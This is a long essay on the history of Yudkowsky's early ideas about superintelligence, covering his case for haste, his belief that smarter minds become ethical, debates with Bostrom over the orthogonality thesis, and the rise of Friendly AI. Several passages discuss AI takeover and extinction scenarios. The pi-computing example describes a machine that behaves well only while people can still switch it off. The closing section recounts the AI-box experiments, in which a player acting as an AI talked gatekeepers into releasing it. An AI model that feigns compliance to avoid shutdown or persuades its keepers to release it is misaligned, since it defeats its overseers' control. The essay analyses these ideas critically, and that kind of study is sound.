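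Den Otter was what Yudkowsky would call a posthumanist, but someone who cared about everyone, and not only about themselves, could raise the same objection and want to wait for a safer kind of Singularity. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could wait that long. He did not expect uploading to reach the average person until 2060. In the meantime, he said, someone would have to prevent a nanotechnological war for 45 years, stop him from writing an AI for 40, and keep dictators from uploading themselves for 20. Den Otter observed that Yudkowsky's own dates still left five years between nanotechnology and AI, enough time to wipe out civilisation.

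By 2000 Yudkowsky had partly accepted that the gap might remain. That March he told someone trying to prevent such a war that the task was hopeless in the long run (Yudkowsky, 2000). He asked instead for the war to be delayed until at least a couple of years after the first nanocomputers, and for nanocomputers as soon as possible. He wanted at least 10^17 operations per second, but would probably need 10^21 to succeed by brute force, a figure he described as a hundred times human capacity running at a hundred times human speed. AI therefore no longer had to arrive before nanotechnology, only before the war, and it would run on early products of the technology he feared. His own account also made even temporary peacekeeping valuable.

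Neither the war he expected nor the weapons had come by 2015. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a half-joking post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks back at the forecast and describes him as having wanted to rush "friendly AI" to prevent grey goo. But the danger he had in mind was war, and in 1999 he wanted to build an AI quickly whether or not anyone could be sure it would be friendly.

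### Peace, lives and conscience

Yudkowsky thought that life as people knew it would end when they either blew themselves up or invented better minds, so he expected that only a superintelligence would prevent the war for good. His own plan for space stations weakens this claim a little, because a few people might survive without a superintelligence. To end the danger, an AI would need enough power to stop every government armed with nanoweapons, and governments that saw this coming might go to war to prevent it.

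The daily death toll is much better established than the danger of war. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people would die during a one-year delay and about 550 million during a ten-year delay, equal to roughly 9% of the six billion people alive in 2000. All four of Yudkowsky's grandparents were alive when he wrote the *Principles*, and he wanted to keep them alive. The argument assumes that a superintelligence would cure ageing and disease almost at once. If it killed everyone instead, an earlier arrival would cause deaths.

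That makes the claim about conscience important, but the claim is too weak for the use he made of it. A superintelligence can have a conscience, but it may not. He wrote that people could at least rely on it not to be "blindly destructive". That may be true, but an AI could destroy people knowingly, to use their atoms for something else.

### When haste wins

*The Plan to Singularity* describes "navigation", Yudkowsky's method for making such choices. It involves listing the possible futures, estimating how each action would change their probabilities, and weighting those changes by how good or bad each future is. In his example, one action leads to a 50% chance of a Singularity and a 30% chance of nanotechnological war, and another leads to 45% and 20%. He did not say which is better. If the war is as bad as the Singularity is good, compared with a future that has neither, the second action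 is better, because it lowers the chance of war by ten percentage points and the chance of a Singularity by only five.

He said that he had never used the arithmetic, because getting the relative quantities right "to within an order of magnitude" was enough to give clear advice. A simple illustration suggests that it was not enough here. Let n be the chance that war comes first, and g the chance that the AI turns out well if it is built. The chance of a good outcome is then (1 − n) × g. The numbers below are invented:

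| Choice | n | g | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haste, if preparation makes no difference | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Haste, if preparation matters a great deal | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Delay | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

Haste is clearly better if g is 0.6 either way, but delay is better if rushing cuts g to 0.2. The answer changes when g under haste falls below 5/9 of its value under delay, or about 0.33 here. An error of a factor of two or three, well within an order of magnitude, can therefore reverse the answer. By his own rule, navigation is the wrong tool for a decision this sensitive to the estimates.

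The chance of war matters just as much, because a smaller risk of war justifies less carelessness. Suppose delay raises n only from 0.1 to 0.2. Haste is then better only if g stays above 8/9 of its value under delay, so even slightly careless work would make delay the better choice.

Counting the deaths during a delay changes the comparison little. If 9% of the people now alive die during a ten-year delay, the average chance that someone alive today reaches the good outcome falls from 30% to 27%, which is still better than the 18% chance without a delay. The daily deaths change which choice is better only when the two are otherwise almost equally safe.

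How a person values the bad outcomes can matter more. The calculation so far treats an AI that wipes out humanity as no better than a war that does, but Yudkowsky thought dying in the creation of something better was preferable to dying in a war. Suppose someone values such an AI at half as much as a good outcome for people. Haste is then worth 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.54, and delay 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 0.40. Haste is again the better choice, even though it leaves people with only an 18% chance. Readers who care mainly about human beings therefore have reason to be wary of arguments for haste from people who don't share that priority.

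In March 1999 Yudkowsky told den Otter that "almost regardless" of whether AI was more likely to be hostile or benevolent, creating it as fast as possible gave a better chance of getting whatever one wanted. Yudkowsky was right if g is the same under haste and delay. Even if g were as low as 0.01, haste would still win by 0.009 to 0.005. This also helps explain why he could say in 1998 that his dedication to the Singularity hardly changed as he varied the odds of the outcomes between 0% and 90%.

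Yudkowsky did consider that some kinds of Singularity might be better than others. In the plan, he supposed for the sake of argument that superintelligences that began as humans would be nicer than those that began as AIs. He still saw no reason to sabotage AI projects, because infighting would make both kinds less likely and war more likely. But he was comparing two technologies here, not asking whether the same AI project might turn out better if its builders took more time.

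Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an undated guide written after the idea of Friendly AI had caught on, describes the chance of the Singularity going wrong as "currently seen as high". Worley expected research to make the Singularity much safer within a few years and wanted it "as soon as possible and as safely as possible". These two aims are compatible only while safety research keeps up with the rest of AI research. Yudkowsky eventually concluded that it would not. In a 2023 article for *Time*, excerpted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for a shutdown and wrote that making superhuman intelligence safe could easily take at least half as long as the sixty-odd years that AI had taken so far.

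In the 1990s he did not think safety needed such work, because he expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to find the right goals for itself.

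## The belief that a smarter mind would be a better one

Yudkowsky's expectation that intelligence would bring good goals came from a theory of how goals work. In December 1996 he admitted to the extropians' list that "The Powers will be ethical" sounded worshipful, but said he based it on long thought about minds with goals. He hoped to find a self-justifying goal, the meaning of life, and compared it to the First Cause of theology, which depends on nothing else. He inferred that this goal would be the same for every mind. He reasoned that a superintelligence that questioned all its goals would look for it and would therefore be ethical. He was then confident enough to add that superintelligences would not kill people off.

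Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Singularity Analysis* and in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, the design study behind it. He announced the design study in September 1998, when it was about half finished.

### Interim and external goals

Yudkowsky expected AIs to act on interim goals while they did not know what, if anything, was worth doing. At some unknown point they would find out, and from then on they would act on external goals. He had no idea what the external goals would be, although he thought the experience of pleasure was the most plausible candidate.

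An AI has to do something before it finds its external goals. In February 1999 Yudkowsky explained to Bostrom how an AI that starts with no goals at all could still make choices:

1. The AI considers two possibilities, that at least one goal has value and that none does. It does not know how likely either is.
2. If no goal has value, all its options are equally good, so this possibility gives it no reason to prefer any of them.
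3. The AI can therefore act as if some goal has value, without believing that one does.
4. It does not know what the valuable goal is, but it can use what it knows about goals in general. For example, thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it, so the AI has a reason to think about this one.

Suppose the AI thinks there is only a 1% chance that anything has value. If something does, option A is 50 units better than option B, and if nothing does, they are equal. The expected value of A is then higher by 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0, or 0.5 units. A smaller chance would shrink the difference, but A would still be better as long as the chance was above zero.

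An AI that reasons this way will normally try to become more intelligent to find out what is worth doing. Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion about his own life in 1996. But an AI that sets aside the possibility that nothing matters still does not know which option is better if something does. For all a blank AI knows, the most valuable thing might be a universe without superintelligence. Yudkowsky also had to assume that greater intelligence usually helps with whatever is valuable, which is plausible but does not follow from logic alone.

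Yudkowsky did not want interim goals to bind the AI. Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, suggested that an AI should always choose what best served its own long-term self-interest, because it would then discover that harming others does not benefit it. Yudkowsky answered that this could at most be a rule of thumb, which external goals would override. He wanted the AI to have no basic rules, "not even to serve the truth".

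### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky's case for expecting a superintelligence to be good has four premises:

1. There may be moral truths, meaning goals that are worth pursuing whatever anyone wants.
2. If there are, a superintelligence would find them.
3. Finding them would move it to act on them.
4. Goals that programmers had merely imposed would not survive as the AI redesigned itself, so they would not get in the way.

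If all four are true, a superintelligence will do what is right, if anything is right. Its makers can be selfish or careless about its goals without changing the outcome, so they can put all their effort into making it intelligent.

Yudkowsky argued for the fourth premise at the greatest length. He distinguished rational goals, which an AI can justify, from arbitrary ones, which it can't. He expected an AI that keeps rewriting itself to examine its goals repeatedly. If it lost a rational goal, it could work it out again from the rest of what it knows, but an arbitrary goal would have to survive every revision because nothing would restore it. He mocked people who expected to still enjoy chocolate after becoming superintelligent, since a taste for chocolate has no deeper justification. He also thought that unusually intelligent people had long been replacing their evolved goals with goals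 of their own.

He gave an 85% chance that there is a point past which rational goals are certain to win, at least in any seed AI that people could design. He thought rational goals were nearly certain to win even without such a point, so the chance he gave imposed goals was much smaller than the remaining 15%. If "nearly certain" means 95% (his text gives no number), that chance was 0.15 × 0.05, or less than 1%. In December 1998 Yudkowsky gave a similar figure, a 1% chance that imposed goals could bring people to "paradise" when they would otherwise face extermination. Nobody had a self-improving AI to test, so these numbers reflect only how sure he felt.

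The fourth premise made safety rules look harmful as well as unnecessary. *Coding a Transhuman AI* contained a "Prime Directive" that forbade programmers to give an AI arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals, and Yudkowsky thought Asimov's Laws of Robotics would violate it. In *AI Prime Directive*, the Australian science fiction writer Damien Broderick (1998) found in this "a touching faith in human powers of understanding and consistency", and asked how a limited mortal could know what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky conceded that the directive might be impossible to follow perfectly, and reworded it. Under the new wording, programmers should not coerce the AI or lie to it, should check its reasoning about goals three times and make sure it knew it was fallible, and should otherwise let it make up its own mind.

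So his optimism in 1998 had only one condition, that the builders leave the AI's goals alone. In 1959, Good had asked for nearly the opposite. He wanted people to give the machines the goal of serving human beings.

### What people could expect

Yudkowsky thought that humanity's fate depended on three questions about superintelligences. Do they care about efficiency, so that they have a use for people's atoms? Do they consider people valuable? And if they do, would they upgrade people by force? He worked through the combinations:

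| Do they need atoms? | Do they value people? | Would they upgrade people by force? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Does not arise | People die |
| Yes | Yes | Either | People become superintelligent or stay human, whichever is more efficient |
| No | Yes | Yes | People become superintelligent |
| No | Yes | No | People live in a simulated world until they grow up |
| No | No | Does not arise | People probably get all the computing capacity they want, or are left alone |

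He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and wrote that the arguments changed every month. If the first two answers were coin tosses, people would die in one case out of four.

The belief that superintelligences would be ethical does not imply that they would spare humanity, because the moral truth might give human beings no special place. Yudkowsky had accepted this by 1998. In a message that Paul Hughes quoted on the list that December, Yudkowsky said he had never proposed to exterminate humanity himself. He was only willing to defer to superintelligence on the question, and would not change his mind even if he knew that everyone would die.

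Yudkowsky took the same position on the "Shiva-Singularity" in the *Principles*. He wrote that all of humanity might still share the goal of creating a superintelligence even if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them, since they would be "dying in the creation of something better". He recommended thinking openly about this possibility, partly because doing so makes it less frightening.

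The claim that a smarter mind would be a better one depends entirely on the argument that intelligence brings good goals. If that argument fails, people would die in the creation of something that is only smarter. Moravec did not need the argument in the same way, because he valued the machines as humanity's descendants.

Bostrom wanted to make sure that superintelligences would be kind to humans and let them upload, whether or not morality required it. Yudkowsky replied that this would be as immoral as torturing children to death, and more certainly evil. Bostrom (1998) answered that people should protect themselves even if doing so was slightly immoral, simply because they want to survive. He added that there were enough resources in the universe to be generous to a few humans, and that if human life turned out to have great moral value, destroying it would be a catastrophe by Yudkowsky's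 own standards.

Yudkowsky's reply also fits badly with his other views. In January 1999 he told another member of the list that nobody, including him, knew what the objective morality was. If he did not know that, he could not be so sure that protecting people was wrong.

### Are there moral truths?

The argument requires only that moral truths might exist, because an AI can act as if they do. This makes it hard to refute by denying that they exist. Bostrom objected instead that people already know a few moral truths. He thought probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun.

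If people know some moral truths, they do not have to leave every moral question to a superintelligence. Bostrom felt fairly sure that it would be right to postpone the Singularity for one year if the delay would greatly improve everyone's chance of surviving it. Yudkowsky would say only that there was at least a 90% probability that torturing innocent people for fun was "not right". Most people are much surer that such torture is wrong than they are of any theory about how goals work, so they have more reason to doubt the theory.

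Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, pointed out that Yudkowsky had overlooked the possibility that a goal might have value for one person and none for anyone else. That person's options would then not all be equally good, so this possibility, unlike the case in which nothing has value, does not cancel out of the calculation. An AI might be right, by its own values, to use Fabulich for spare parts, and he would be right, by his own values, to oppose anyone who wanted to build it.

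Yudkowsky answered the same day that he had since separated interim goals from objective morality. He said the AI now assumed only that one option in each choice was "most correct", and that Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he liked. This change lets the AI keep making choices, but it removes the reason for other people to trust those choices, because the option most correct to the AI might be terrible for everyone else.

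Moral truths might also exist but be truths about human ideas. Bostrom observed that "moral" and "good" are words in a human language, and that it would not be surprising if their meaning were tied to human concerns. A superintelligence could then work out exactly what people mean by "good", as an anthropologist can learn a religion's rules without converting.

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky gave a historical reason for deferring to greater intelligence. A Neanderthal could never have understood the modern debate about how to make choices, and Yudkowsky believed that he himself would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years. He expected that at least as many important arguments remained to be found. This is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to know more about morality, if there is anything to know. But the people who made moral progress in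 the past had largely the same feelings as everyone else, so their history is little evidence of what greater knowledge would do to a mind with quite different motives.

### Does knowing what is good move a mind to do it?

Bostrom accepted in 1998 that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but he doubted that it would have to care, and mentioned that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. Yudkowsky could reply that wicked people have emotions that compete with their reason. He thought this conflict was an accident of evolution, and that only a "foolhardy sadist" would build it into an AI. A machine without human emotions would lack greed and anger, but it would also lack sympathy, which is a large part of what makes people behave well.

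Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a belief alone can move anyone to act. David Hume held that it cannot do so without a desire, while Immanuel Kant held that reason can be enough. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of Chalmers' paper, explains that if Kant was right, people will have less control over the values of a superintelligent machine, but the more rational the machine is, the better its values will be.

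A follower of Kant might say that anyone who really understands that torture is wrong will be moved not to do it, and that a person who feels nothing has only learned how to use the word "wrong". On this view moral understanding always motivates, but it is much harder to show that a superintelligence would have it. A machine could be brilliant at predicting, planning and inventing while only knowing how to use the word. Either moral understanding requires only this kind of intelligence, in which case it may not move the machine, or it requires something more, which a superintelligent machine may lack.

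The same problem affects the AI that starts without goals. Even if it works out that option A is better than option B, it will not choose A unless something in it makes it choose the better option. A chess program that ranks every legal move will not play until somebody writes the instruction to play the top-ranked one. Similarly, an AI that picks the "most correct" option must contain an instruction to do so, which its programmers wrote. It therefore has a goal from the beginning, though a very abstract one.

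Bostrom thought any intelligent agent needs a goal, because intelligent behaviour means acting for a purpose. His example was a shrewd military commander who feels no emotion but still needs to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy. Yudkowsky described his own most fundamental value as "do what is right", and expected logic to leave an AI with this value for a considerable time. Bostrom answered that it sounded almost like "do what is the best thing to do", which is empty. The value would at least make an AI look for the right answer, but the builders would have had to give it to the AI, and they could not tell from it what the AI would do next.

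### Would a machine discard its arbitrary goals?

Yudkowsky argued that an AI could discard an imposed goal on purpose, because the goal has no justification, or lose it by accident while redesigning itself.

To drop a goal on purpose, the AI must care whether its goals are justified. Many people don't care whether theirs are. A father may learn that he loves his daughter only because evolution favoured parents who loved their children, and this normally gives him no wish to stop. Bostrom made a similar point about AI in February 1999. He was willing to let a superintelligence think about morality and change its fundamental values, because he expected that it would not want to change them. He was even tempted to define a fundamental value as a preference that one would not want to change.

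Yudkowsky objected that people change their fundamental values every time they change religion. His own had gone from surviving, to serving humanity, to bringing about the Singularity, to doing what is right. Bostrom answered that values can change without a rational choice, as they do at puberty. He also argued that the values people profess are often not what drives them, or they would all be willing to suffer torment and death for their ideologies, and that people sometimes discover that two of their values conflict and have to compromise. He later added that a New Age believer who loses faith in healing crystals has corrected a factual mistake rather than changed a value.

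These answers are a little too convenient, because if every change turns out to be irrational, or not really about fundamental values, no example could count against Bostrom. But a machine that knows exactly what it wants, and can predict what it will do after a change, has much less reason than a confused human to give up its goal.

Yudkowsky had a better case for accidental loss. On 25 February 1999 he set objective morality aside and argued that an AI's choices would shift as it became more intelligent, though he allowed that the shift might appear only in the third decimal place of its priorities. Early the next day, in *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) described two AIs identical except for their goals. Bostrom's AI starts with the goal of maximising joy and has no justification for it. Yudkowsky's AI arrives at much the same goal by interim reasoning, so the reasons for it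 are spread throughout its knowledge. Both have precautions such as "Don't harm humans", and at first they make the same choices.

Each AI then replaces its goal system with a more efficient one. Yudkowsky's AI can rebuild its goal from the reasons it still has. Bostrom's AI may decide that its unexplained goal is left over from a bad design and not carry it over, and nobody can then predict what it will do. Yudkowsky had a particular reason to worry about this, because he had realised that day that his own design did not need a goal system. He thought a goal with reasons behind it would survive such surprises. In *Summary*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote, "Whack an integrated goal and it regenerates," and added that this had nothing to do with morality.

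This is sensible engineering advice, but it weakens the argument that intelligence brings goodness. Reasons spread throughout an AI's knowledge can protect a bad goal as well as a good one. An accident that destroys an imposed goal won't necessarily leave a moral one in its place. Builders who want a kind AI can also use the same method. Yudkowsky told Bostrom that he would be "a lot happier" if Bostrom chose the AI's knowledge and rules of thumb so as to produce the interim goals he wanted. If that works, the builders' choices affect which goals the AI ends up with.

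### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom later turned his side of the debate into a general claim, the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and "final goal" to mean something an agent wants for its own sake. He pictured intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph on which every point is a possible mind. He allowed a few exceptions. A very unintelligent mind may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

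The thesis is easiest to defend if Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot move a mind to act, but Bostrom did not rely on this. Even if some beliefs can, a strong enough desire might override them, or a highly intelligent mind might never acquire them. Such a mind might also be too alien to have anything like human beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also allowed that some goals might be irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he does not care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom argued that even so, the man could be excellent at planning, and therefore highly intelligent. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that move every fully rational agent, a superintelligence might lack whatever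 it needs to grasp them.

He thought most agents would protect their final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal later. But an agent might, for example, adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or delete part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and rarely matters. In these cases the agent's existing goals give it a reason for the change, and it does not give up a goal just because the goal is arbitrary.

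The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, and superintelligences with terrible goals could be possible but rare. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the practical conclusion that high intelligence does not guarantee that an AI will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or the objective moral good. If agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, people should not be extremely confident beforehand that their own AI will not seek it. This is enough to defeat the view that builders can ignore an AI's goals, because that view depends on intelligence guaranteeing good ones.

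One can object that Bostrom's thesis is true by definition, since he counts only skill at reaching goals as intelligence. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defends the thesis and makes the same distinction, using "wisdom" for the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. A critic might answer that a mind that never asks this is not very intelligent. Bostrom can accept the critic's use of the word, because a machine that planned superbly but lacked wisdom would be dangerous even if people didn't call it intelligent.

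*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values. It argues that evolved intelligence always comes with values, because what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and it calls stories about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic. The point about animals is fair, but a tiger's values don't help the deer it hunts. Likewise, even if every intelligent machine must have values, they need not include concern for people.

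A more promising reply starts from the fact that nobody can fully write down a complicated goal such as human welfare. An AI would have to learn it, and learning what to want may involve reasoning about what is worth wanting, which could include ethics. The reply applies to the machines people would most like to build. But an AI can learn what its makers want without asking whether they are right to want it, and it needs some motive to learn at all. The reply also doesn't cover simple goals, which programmers could write down.

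*Against Coercion* (2026) makes the recent argument closest to Yudkowsky's. It argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about them. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then follow them whatever its designers wanted. But the paper also holds that moral agents deserve praise and blame only because they can break moral rules. If so, a genuine moral agent could know the moral truth and act against it, as people often do.

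### A machine that wants only digits of pi

Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to calculate decimal places of pi. Even if such a machine were superintelligent, had read every work of moral philosophy and could explain every moral argument better than its author, its only final goal would still be to produce as many digits as possible.

Someone tells the machine that turning the Earth into computers would be wrong. It agrees, and gives two reasons the person had not thought of. It then compares its plans by how many digits each would produce. Whether a plan is wrong matters only if that affects the number of digits, for instance because people would fight a machine they considered wicked. The machine may therefore behave very well while people can still switch it off.

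The machine also knows that its goal is arbitrary, since its programmers could just as easily have chosen the square root of two. Suppose it expects to produce 10^30 digits if it keeps its goal, and only 10^12 if it rewrites itself to do what is right, because it would then have more worthwhile things to do. It judges the two futures by the number of digits, so it keeps its goal.

A Kantian could call the machine irrational, and might be correct. But this kind of irrationality does not slow the machine's calculations, just as Parfit's man can still plan his week. If the Kantian says instead that the machine does not truly understand morality, that concedes that a mind can be intelligent enough to take apart a planet without such understanding, so people cannot count on intelligence to protect them.

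Yudkowsky's point about redesign is a harder problem for the machine. As it changes, it will have to decide what counts as calculating a digit, including whether it must store the digit afterwards and whether a repeated or incorrect digit counts. Its goal could well change as it answers these questions. But it has strong reason to answer them carefully, and none of the answers is likely to include looking after people.

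Answering Yudkowsky's own three questions shows that people die if the machine computes the digits of pi, whether or not there are any moral truths. Pi has infinitely many digits, so the machine always has a use for more atoms, and it does not value people.

The example makes it hard to believe that great intelligence and a knowledge of ethics are enough to make a machine good. It does not show that anyone would mistakenly build the machine it describes, and presumably nobody would build it on purpose.

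### A default in case the argument fails

In February 1999 Bostrom suggested a compromise that did not depend on which of them was right. Builders would give a superintelligence respect for human rights as a fundamental value. Once it was intelligent enough to avoid stupid mistakes, they would also give it full freedom to think about morality and full control over its own motives. The superintelligence would then discover any objective morality that motivated every intelligent mind, and adopt it in place of the original value. If no such morality existed, it would keep its respect for human rights and people would be safe.

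Yudkowsky said he would be happy with this "as a rational outcome of the debate", but he still preferred interim goals. He feared that an AI might go insane if an initial goal and the interim version of the same goal gave it different priorities.

The compromise has a more serious drawback if the default is badly written and the AI does not replace it. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had described such a case, in which an AI with a rigid definition of "human" keeps people alive for billions of years and forbids them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. Bostrom had suggested a safeguard clause that would let humans or their descendants democratically overrule the other rules. But neither knew how to write values or safeguards that an AI would keep as it redesigned itself.

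By September 2000 Yudkowsky had accepted part of the compromise. He still expected interim goals to appear in one form or another, but he now believed programmers could also give an AI default goals, in case there was no "meaning of life" for it to find.

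## How Friendliness became the condition, 2000 to 2003

The default goals that Yudkowsky accepted in September 2000 were a safeguard in case a superintelligence found no moral truth to follow. Over the next two or three years, he came to treat Friendliness as a design requirement for every serious AI project, and finally as the condition of any good outcome.

Someone who holds any of these views will tell AI builders to work on Friendliness. The views differ on what to do if the AI is ready to run before that work is finished. Builders who see Friendliness as insurance can go ahead without it if they are in a hurry. Builders who see it as a requirement will consider the AI unfinished, but they may still run it if a war or a careless rival seems close. Builders who see it as the condition have nothing to gain by running the AI without it.

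### The Institute's purpose in 2000

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Institute's tax return for that year gives its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". American charities file these returns after the year has ended, so the wording probably dates from 2001, when Yudkowsky was working intensively on Friendly AI. It therefore may not show that Friendliness was part of the mission from the start.

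A message of 3 September 2000 is better evidence. Natasha Vita-More, a prominent extropian, asked whether the Institute meant to study the coming Singularity and find ways to deal with the growth of machine intelligence, or to exercise a belief system. "Neither," Yudkowsky (2000) replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that this was known to be much more promising than any other course of action, and that time was valuable. The Institute later did something close to one of the purposes he rejected, finding ways to deal with machine intelligence.

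Two days earlier Yudkowsky had marked large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* as obsolete. (The oldest archived copy of the Institute's website dates from 14 September.) In a note to the plan, he explained that he now understood seed AI better and that a private team might be able to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. He did not mention safety. He still considered the old strategy "a valid fallback plan" if the problem turned out to be harder, although it would have let anyone interested work on the AI's source code.

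### Getting it right the first time

The extropians were arguing about why an AI would want to be friendly. One of them assumed the question would be a primary area of research for the Institute. Yudkowsky answered that one does not perform "research" in this area: "One gets it right the first time." He wanted to design an AI that was a friend to its makers and would therefore recover from any of their mistakes.

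These two claims are strange together, because having only one attempt is normally a reason to do more research. Yudkowsky could make both because he expected the AI to do much of the work. When the same person asked about mistakes the AI might make in programming itself, Yudkowsky said that a smart enough AI would not make any, and that one that was not smart enough would know this and help its makers add safeguards.

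An AI might fall between these two cases, clever enough to rewrite itself but not to notice its mistakes. The safeguards would also protect only what Yudkowsky called the AI's "own goals", so they would help people only if its makers had got those goals right.

By 24 September Yudkowsky was complaining that he had been talking about this for weeks and that nobody bothered to distinguish what an AI wants for its own sake from what it wants only as a means. In October he traded comments with Ben Goertzel, who seemed to imagine a Friendly AI growing more intelligent slowly, within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one, as engineers build a bridge to carry more weight than it probably ever will.

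### From subpaper to book

In September 2000 Yudkowsky told the list that he was taking time off from *Coding a Transhuman AI* to write a small subpaper on Friendly AI. On 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that the subpaper had taken eight months because it was more than twice as long as the rest of the work put together. He was circulating it among academics and futurists for comment before an official launch.

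Yudkowsky recorded how it grew in a version history at the end of *Creating Friendly AI*:

| Date in 2001 | Version | Size | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January | 0.2 | 187K | Online as an unfinished section of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, with no link from the Institute's site |
| 14 February | 0.3 | 363K | Much new material |
| 21 March | 0.4 | 437K | Part on the goals of seed AIs finished |
| 9 April | 0.9a | 744K | Vast amounts of new material |
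| 18 April | 0.9 | 748K | Open for comment, with a link from the Institute's site |
| 18 May | 0.9.02 | 782K | Separated from the rest of *Coding a Transhuman AI* |
| 15 June | 1.0 | 909K | Formal launch |

Friendliness had been one section of a manual on how to build an AI, but in May it got its own book.

The Institute's *Guidelines on Friendly AI* came out alongside version 1.0, though Timelines dates them one day earlier, to 14 June. They recommended design features to AI projects, including some that might soon become necessary for "forward compatibility". Presumably this meant an early AI should already contain whatever a more intelligent version would need.

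The Institute had begun to approach other AI projects a little earlier. On 8 April, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that it could now accept tax-deductible donations. In a longer notice, published in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he wrote that the Singularity Institute was starting to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". Its long-term purpose was still to implement the Singularity directly, by building the seed AI that would become the first AI to surpass human intelligence.

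### "A bit more complicated"

Yudkowsky revised *The Singularitarian Principles* on 19 April 2001, the day after he released the draft. Under the heading "Apotheosis", he recalled having once been sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical. He still called this "probably true", but added that "with the invention of Friendly AI, things have gotten a bit more complicated".

He did not say what the complication was, but his next sentences suggest it. On his old view, either an objective morality exists and a superintelligence will follow it, or nothing is worth doing. Friendly AI gives people a choice in the second case, because they can give the AI a goal. Yudkowsky wrote that if there was no objective morality, he would currently choose Apotheosis, endless growth for every human being. If there was one, he refused to hope for an Apotheosis that went against it. He therefore put the "ultimate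 good" first and human flourishing second, and he needed Friendliness mainly in case the ultimate good did not exist.

Friendly AI appears twice more in the revised *Principles*. Under Globalism, Yudkowsky mentioned "the 'Friendly AI' version of the Singularity", in which an enormous force might still respect every individual's choices. He evidently thought other versions were also worth working towards. Under Intelligence, he explained that Friendly AI placed such emphasis on matching or exceeding human philosophical ability because people of any period, himself included, get so much wrong. He presented Friendly AI as an application of his trust in intelligence, although it had begun as a precaution in case that trust was misplaced.

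The revision kept the case for haste. Yudkowsky saw no point in leaving the Singularity to a later generation, because delay "would not alter the fundamental options facing the human species". This made sense when the options were a superweapon and a superintelligence, but delay improves one of those options if builders can use the extra time to make the superintelligence Friendly. The revision also kept the principle of Nonsuppression, which rules out bans on dangerous technologies.

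Perhaps he had not yet rewritten these parts. Elsewhere in the *Principles* he still hoped that things would pick up shortly "with the creation of the Singularity Institute", though it was already almost nine months old. But he had not changed his mind about bans. In the new draft's table of contents, he put a minus sign beside regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology altogether) and a plus sign beside "selective support".

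### A tenth of the effort

By June 2001 Yudkowsky was describing the stakes in stronger terms. He wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that success could bring arbitrarily large benefits, that failure could do arbitrarily large harm, and that the future of humanity depended on the outcome. His glossary defines an "unFriendly AI" as one that its makers did not design on Friendly AI principles, or one whose Friendliness has failed catastrophically. It adds that, intuitively, such an AI exterminates humanity if it is more intelligent than people.

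Taken literally, the glossary already makes Friendliness the condition of a good outcome. But it uses the same word for an AI that lacks a certain design and an AI that kills people. A definition cannot show that an AI without that design would always kill people, and Yudkowsky had called the opposite "probably true" two months earlier.

Yudkowsky also did not slow down, and in July 2001 the Institute formally began developing Flare, the programming language he had proposed in his plan. In February 2002 a list member described Friendliness and self-improvement as separate applications that programmers would add on top of a general AI. Yudkowsky replied with the formula "Seed AI = General AI + self-improving AI + Friendly AI" and guessed that the three parts would take 80%, 10% and 10% of the effort.

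In 1999 a seed AI was any AI that could redesign itself into something smarter. Now the definition also required Friendliness. The estimate that Friendliness would take 10% of the effort explains how he could accept this requirement and still be in a hurry. If time is proportional to effort, leaving out Friendliness would shorten a ten-year project by only one year.

Yudkowsky also tested whether people could keep a dangerous AI confined. Twice in 2002, in March and July, he played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, and both gatekeepers did. They were only two people, and they had much less to lose than the keepers of a real AI would. But if a person could talk his way out, builders had little reason to expect confinement to make up for a mistake in a superintelligence's goals.

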